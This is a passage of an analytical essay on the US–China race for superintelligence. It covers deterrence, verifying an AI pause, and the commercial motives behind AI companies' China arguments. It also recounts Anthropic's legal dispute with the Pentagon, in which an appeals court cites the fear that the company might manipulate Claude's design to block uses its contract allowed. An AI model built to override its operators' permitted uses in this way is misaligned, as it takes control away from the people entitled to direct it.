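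Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves the United States in a trap. It could race without a serious risk of war only if one of these things were true:

- China did not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to.
- The United States kept its project secret. But it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see.
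- China thought it was likely to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

They add that Amodei's phrases, "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991", give Chinese and Russian leaders reason to worry. They also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* also show how cautious governments have been. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, even though China had no nuclear weapons until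 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear equipment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

It is also unclear when China would act. AI improves a little with every model, and the data centres that train new models also run existing ones for ordinary customers. No single month would obviously be China's last chance to stop the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already described the situation between the AI superpowers. American companies have since built far stronger models, and there is no public evidence that China has tried to stop them. That doesn't rule out quiet sabotage, since a corrupted training run can look like an ordinary software fault.

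Taiwan may be the more likely place for a war to start. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China could also cut off the chips that the American lead depends on by blockading the island, without attacking American territory.

China has tolerated American models that are several months ahead and would probably continue to do so. But it would have much more reason to attack if it believed that the United States would soon be able to destroy its nuclear deterrent. The coalition's position would therefore become more dangerous as it neared an advantage that could force China to accept its terms.

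Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips, building AI-enabled weapons and enforcing export controls. They reject only a bid for monopoly, such as a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Supporters of the entente strategy could follow this advice, but they would have to say plainly that they did not want to undo China's deterrent, and convince China that they meant it.

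### Who would hold the lead?

The entente strategy assumes that the world is safer if democracies lead in AI. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, argues that this confuses whether a country is autocratic, which depends on how it treats its own people, with whether it is aggressive, which should be other countries' main concern.

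By that test, the magazine thinks the United States is the greater danger. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after the September 2001 attacks, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. It compares his entente to the alliances that helped turn a local crisis into the First World War.

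The distinction between autocratic and aggressive countries is useful, and Amodei mostly skips over it in his essays. But Current Affairs overstates its case when it calls the Chinese threat "baseless". China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it threatens to take Taiwan by force. The magazine's test also leaves out the repression of people who live under an autocracy, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a lead.

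A president who wants to start a war may have to persuade a legislature, face a free press and win another election, while a dictator has fewer obstacles. These checks have often failed to stop American wars, as the magazine's examples show. They would be weaker still if AI did the work of the soldiers and officials who can now refuse to take part.

Katzke and Futerman see a danger even if the United States wins the race and keeps control of its AI. If superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, whoever controlled it could also overpower everyone else at home. That might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. A race makes such a takeover more likely because the winner would have to work quickly and in secret, with little oversight from Congress or the public.

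Amodei has given much the same warning. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed the dangers of a "country of geniuses", including that "a dictator or rogue corporate actor" might control it. He proposes to guard against this with the legal safeguards he wants every member of the coalition to adopt.

The main problem with Amodei's answer is that if powerful AI arrives as soon as he expects, the US government could have the lead years before it has the safeguards. The United States already restricts chip sales, and its companies are already ahead, but it hasn't passed the laws he wants against mass surveillance or the domestic use of autonomous weapons.

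President Trump has shown little interest in such limits. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Amodei's safeguards are meant for a president who is neither strong nor smart. A company can refuse some government uses of its models, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a government can turn to another supplier.

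A lead also passes to whoever takes power next. If an American government stopped respecting courts or elections, an autocrat would control the advantage that democracies had built up. Other members of the coalition could object, but they would depend on American models and would have little power to take them away from that government.

Democracies would not necessarily be safer if they fell behind. American companies would still be building powerful AI if China were level with them, and a would-be dictator in Washington could still misuse it. The danger comes from a few people controlling very capable AI, whatever the size of the lead over China. But a race can make it worse, because a government can use the foreign threat to justify secrecy and emergency powers. Democracies could reduce the danger by giving their armed forces the most powerful models only if the safeguards are in place.

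### Could inspectors check an agreement?

In January 2026, Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, given its value and "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". By December he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that he put the chances at "very low" but said "we should try".

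Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they think both governments would prefer not to race. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so neither can believe the other's promise to hold back.

They illustrate this with points. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's table has the 2 and the 0 reversed, but its explanation of the game requires this order.)

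These numbers show how much trust an agreement needs. Call the chance that the rival holds back *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11%. The result changes if racing alone is worth more:

| Points for racing alone | Chance that the rival holds back must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
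| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | No chance is high enough |

Katzke and Futerman give the lone racer only 2 points because they expect it to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks democracies could win safely would choose a much higher number and need much better proof that China was keeping its word. In the last row, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So people who disagree about whether an agreement could work may actually be disagreeing about how good winning would be.

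An agreement would still need a way to detect cheating. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which satellites can spot. Katzke and Futerman would add outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring features in the chips themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could report their rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach them from known points. They also suggest that an AI inspector could read a company's code and report only whether the company complied, without revealing secrets.

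Most of these are still proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armies want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They rely instead on the threat of sabotage to enforce restraint. Amodei was right in January that no enforcement mechanism existed, but that does not show that nobody could build one.

His case for export controls partly supports the idea. If smugglers would struggle to hide a trade in millions of chips, as he argues, a country would also struggle to hide that many from inspectors. If developers learn to train powerful AI with a few ordinary chips, an agreement would become much harder to check, but export controls would stop working too. Rendall and colleagues expect this to happen in the long run, so an agreement might last for years rather than permanently.

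It is harder to tell what a data centre is doing. From outside, reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers, since the model spends much of its time writing answers in both cases, though Katzke and Futerman expect work on superintelligence to look quite different from civilian AI. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were computing, and neither government has shown that it would let the other do that.

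### Do talks go better from strength?

Anthropic wrote in its *2028* paper that the prospects for working with China on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". A country that is far ahead has more to offer and can slow down without immediately falling behind. China would also have more to gain from a deal if it did not expect to catch up.

China's response to Amodei's September essay suggests a problem with seeking a decisive lead. Amodei called for a slowdown, but he also asked Washington to deny China chips, chip-making equipment and rented computing power. China's commerce ministry objected, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper "sound global AI governance".

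Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown a strategy to contain China, while Trump called it a conspiracy that benefits China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

China can reasonably object to a freeze that stops both countries where they are now, because American models would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. A shared ceiling would be easier for China to accept, because it could keep working until it reached the same level. But the United States would then have to give up its lead in models, which the entente strategy is meant to protect.

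Nuclear history gives some support to both views. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. On the other hand, NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. The new missiles helped in that case because the United States was willing to give them up in exchange for Soviet cuts.

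The closest equivalent today would be an offer to relax the chip controls in return for inspections. Anthropic's paper does not propose one, and Amodei wants tighter controls. Without such an offer, a larger lead may convince China that talks are a way to keep it behind. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, also challenges the paper's assumption that transformative AI will arrive within two years. If it takes much longer, the coalition would have to keep up the pressure for many years, and China would have more time to make its own chips and less need for a deal.

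Some cooperation would be possible without a treaty or equal strength. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose that countries share methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. The United States could do this while it was ahead and without lifting export controls, but it would have to make sure the methods did not also help China build more powerful models.

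## How much should commercial interest discount the claims?

Every AI company that has called for an American lead would profit from some of the policies it advocates to secure that lead. That is a good reason to check its forecasts and policy proposals carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong. Nvidia, which disputes the case for chip controls, also has billions of dollars at stake.

### What the companies stand to gain

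Defence contracts are the most obvious gain, but they are fairly small. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept sued to get. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

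When Anthropic signed, $200 million was about a seventh of its quarterly revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, its quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $200 million about every 26 hours.

Investors' confidence is worth far more to Anthropic than the Pentagon contract. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, and the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, the Associated Press reported. A 1% rise in that value would be about $17.5 billion, nearly 90 times the most the Pentagon contract could have paid.

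Anthropic also needs investors to expect very fast growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Amodei also relies on the forecast that AI will improve AI when he argues that a short lead over China could become a lasting one. Anyone who believes this forecast has a reason to buy Anthropic's shares as well as to worry about China.

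Outside shareholders have limited power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the board. The company is also legally required to balance profit against its public mission. These arrangements reduce the pressure to maximise profit, but the company still has to pay for its chips.

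Chip controls help American AI companies by weakening Chinese competitors and, while chips are scarce, leaving more of them for American buyers. The table lists each company's main interests.

| Company | What it could gain if officials accept the argument | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors, more chips, investor confidence | Freedom from government control, Chinese-owned customers |
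| OpenAI | Cheap power, relief from state laws, free use of copyrighted work, defence contracts | Freedom from government control |
| Google and Microsoft | Government cloud and defence contracts, faster permits for data centres | Foreign cloud customers, if export limits are broad |
| Meta | Relief from state laws, official support for open models | Freedom to release open models, if officials see them as a gift to China |
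| Nvidia | Sales to new American data centres | Sales to China |

If a company persuades the government that its product could decide wars, the government may want to run the company, which would be a serious loss of control. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among its political risks.

### How the companies use China in lobbying

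Most of the lobbying money comes from companies with large older businesses. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh added up the companies' federal lobbying spending from 2020 to August 2025. Meta spent $90.9 million, Amazon $84.5 million, Google $58.2 million and Microsoft $44.2 million. OpenAI spent $2.6 million, Nvidia $2.2 million and Anthropic $1.4 million.

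These totals cover every subject, including taxes and app stores. To isolate AI, Dinesh searched the titles of bills for words such as "algorithms" and "deepfakes". Eight companies reported lobbying on a combined 401 bills in 2024, of which 84 had such a title. Microsoft had 30 of the 84, OpenAI nine and Anthropic four. But this search misses bills on defence or electricity, which matter more to the argument about China. It found none for Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces.

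Dinesh also compared seven companies' submissions with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Some of the matches are very specific, which makes them better evidence of influence than a shared wish for faster permits. For example, Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed exploring one.

He overstates the case twice. He argues that the similarities cannot be a coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider public comments, but that law applies to binding regulations, and the plan was not one. He also counts Google among the opponents of stricter enforcement of chip controls, although Google had asked for more money to enforce them.

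Dinesh did not count how often the companies mentioned China, but *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It is a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, in which the researchers looked for recurring ideas. One was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI. Industry witnesses frequently appealed to competition between countries, and senators used similar language. This method can identify an argument that suits the companies, but it cannot show whether the companies believe it.

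*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led both American parties to sacrifice regulation. It cites the May 2025 Senate hearing, where Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier, he had told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. His change of position suited OpenAI, but opinion in Washington had shifted in the same direction.

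Technology companies used the argument about competition with China before they applied it to frontier AI. During Joe Biden's presidency, Congress considered two antitrust bills, one of which would have opened Apple's and Google's app stores to competitors. Dozens of former security officials argued that such reforms would weaken America against China. The Heritage Foundation's *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* described this as part of a campaign by the companies. Heritage is hawkish on China, so it wasn't disputing that the rivalry is real.

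More recently, in 2025, the industry opposed a California bill on automated decisions partly by arguing that America must dominate AI, and legislators delayed the vote, according to SOMO's *The United States*. It is hard to see how rules for automated decisions about Californians would help China build better models.

The companies and their backers also spend money on elections and advertising. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a technological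 threat.

### When the argument cost money

Anthropic has given up some revenue because of its views on China. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, even if they operate elsewhere. Amodei later said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars. That figure is Anthropic's own, but it is more than the Pentagon contract could have paid. The company also had a commercial reason for the ban, which made it harder for others to train competing models on Claude's outputs.

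Amodei has also attacked an important partner's business. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic needs, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic would have kept quiet if it only wanted to please its suppliers and the White House.

Anthropic's support for binding rules is harder to judge. It endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win rules that would favour it. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, accepted that regulation often helps established companies but pointed out that Anthropic has long been sincere about safety.

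SB 53 also counts against Sacks's charge. Most of its duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would be exempt from them. But Anthropic already published the kind of plans the law requires, so the law required little new work from it and made its competitors publish them too.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wrote that it had supported the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. It wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

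Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. Amodei said that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose targets without a person, but he did not rule them out permanently.

The talks collapsed in February 2026. Officials threatened either to compel Anthropic's cooperation under a law meant for emergencies or to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. Amodei pointed out that officials were treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

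Hegseth implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. That could have ruined the company, because Amazon and Google supply computing power to both Anthropic and the Pentagon. The official letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower, but Anthropic still went to court. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the letter applied only to the use of Claude in work for the department and left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

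The Pentagon looked for replacements for Claude, and by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). That month it said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). In September it expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

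The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

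On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

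Beyond the loss of the contract, Anthropic saw some business customers pause projects because of the designation, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. The company also warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quoted an Axios report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour.

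The dispute probably brought Anthropic some business too. The day after Trump's order, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Particle News reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed its draft prospectus. The dispute probably explains little of that growth, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, many of which were buying Claude to write software.

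Anthropic probably did not plan the dispute as publicity. In February the company could not know that the designation would be narrow, and losing Amazon and Google would have cost it far more than new app users could bring in. So the dispute is good evidence that Anthropic sincerely wants limits on how democracies use AI.

The dispute with the Pentagon is weaker evidence about China. A company that cared only about America's military lead would have given the Pentagon whatever it wanted. The dispute also exposed a problem with Amodei's position. If AI is as important to war as he says, the government has a stronger reason to object when a private company decides how the military may use it.

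### Nvidia profits from the opposite view

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China, 13% of its revenue. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US chip export controls a failure. He argues that they push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that America gains more if the world's developers keep building on American technology.

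Huang has also said that "China Hawk" should be a "badge of shame", according to congressional testimony from American Compass. The conservative think tank accuses executives like him of putting short-term profit before the national interest. Critics of Anthropic accuse Amodei of much the same thing, although he and Huang want opposite policies.

Amodei says chip controls slow China down and Huang says they don't, and both have a profit motive. One of them must be right, so a profit motive isn't enough to refute a claim. Settling the question requires evidence about China's chip production, most of which currently supports Amodei on the next few years. Huang may have a better case over a longer period, because Amodei himself expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually.

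A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from hearing them make a claim. Suppose you think a claim has a 40% chance of being true before anyone speaks. The table uses invented figures for three speakers.

| Speaker | Chance of making the claim if it is true | Chance of making it if it is false | How likely you should then think it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 73% |
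| Profits from the claim | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Loses money by making it | 60% | 10% | 80% |

Out of 100 such claims, 40 are true and 60 are false. The speaker who profits would make 38 of the true ones and 48 of the false ones, so 38 of the 86 claims you hear from that speaker, or 44%, are true. That is slightly above the original 40%, so you have learned very little, but you have no reason to think the claim less likely than before. If the speaker offers evidence you can check, such as a count of chips, you can judge that separately.

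### Three tests

The companies all cited competition with China in 2025, but each asked for something that suited its own business. OpenAI wanted free use of copyrighted work, Meta wanted support for open models, and Microsoft wanted to sell more cloud services abroad. Their business models can explain why these requests differed, since the threat they cited was the same.

Anthropic does better on this test, because chip controls would help against the threat it describes. But the controls also cost it almost nothing, since it sells no chips and has already given up its Chinese-owned customers. Its request for compulsory testing is more informative, because testing could delay its own products. Its call for a slowdown would also be more informative if it were willing to slow down alone, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that it isn't and that it wants the whole industry to slow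 down together. That preference is consistent with Amodei's fear of losing the lead to a less careful company, but it also protects Anthropic's market position.

One test is whether the speaker made the claim before it was profitable, or when it could cost the company money. Amodei told a Senate committee in July 2023 that America had to secure its AI supply chain to keep its lead, two years before Anthropic's Pentagon contract and more than a year before his entente essay. Anthropic was already raising money from investors, so he had something to gain, but he has since repeated the argument even when it angered the White House and Nvidia.

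Google's record is weaker evidence of sincerity. Its rule against weapons work had lost it defence business, and it signed its Pentagon contract five months after dropping the rule. Hassabis may have changed his mind because the world had changed, but the new view was also more profitable. OpenAI has given up little for its views on China, so outsiders have little evidence of this kind for judging its sincerity.

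People without a commercial stake agree on the mildest claim. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony by a Georgetown University researcher, describes chips, models and the money behind them as areas of "intense competition with China". Biden's officials seem to have thought the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report that they privately judged every move by whether it kept China from winning.

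Agreement in Washington is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials and executives often hear the argument from one another. Fortune (2026) reported that at a March 2026 forum meant to bring the two groups together, both described the race as existential, and China came up in nearly every session. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that the loudest supporters of the race came mainly from technology companies and the defence establishment.

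Outsiders agree much less on the stronger claims. Chan told Congress that China was pursuing "a different approach to AI", which casts some doubt on the idea that both countries are racing towards the same goal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who have no AI company to promote, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. There is open disagreement on the remedies. Axios (2025) reported that in June 2025 Senator Chris Murphy called the idea that regulation would make America lose the race a "fraud" by companies that want profits. He wanted America to beat China, but thought it needed regulation to do so.

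### Which parts deserve a discount?

The proposed remedies deserve the largest discount. A company knows which policies would help it and has little reason to look for others that would protect the country just as well. The clearest case is OpenAI's claim that the race would be over without fair use, because the data would also remain available if AI companies paid copyright holders a standard fee. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) described OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing Washington to block state laws. Blocking those laws would save the companies money even if China had no AI industry.

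Claims of urgency deserve a smaller discount, because AI has improved very fast and outsiders can measure that. They still deserve some, because an approaching deadline helps a company raise money and makes legislators less likely to wait for better evidence. Anthropic called 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" six months before it sold shares to the public. It makes sense to rely on outsiders' measurements for how fast models are improving, and to treat the companies' predicted dates as one forecast among several.

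How confident companies sound is the hardest thing to correct for, because they adjust it to their audience. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger. Neither an alarming tone nor a reassuring one is a reliable guide, because a company that wants to sell shares prefers to sound normal but also lists every risk it can think of, in case shareholders sue over an omission.

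How much to discount a claim for commercial interest does not depend on how extreme the claim is. Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence are the most alarming thing any of these leaders has said about a lead, but Anthropic has little to gain from them, since they could frighten customers and make the government more eager to take control. Commercial interest is therefore a poor explanation for what he said. There is still good reason to doubt the claim, because a rival's weapons are physically hard to find and destroy.
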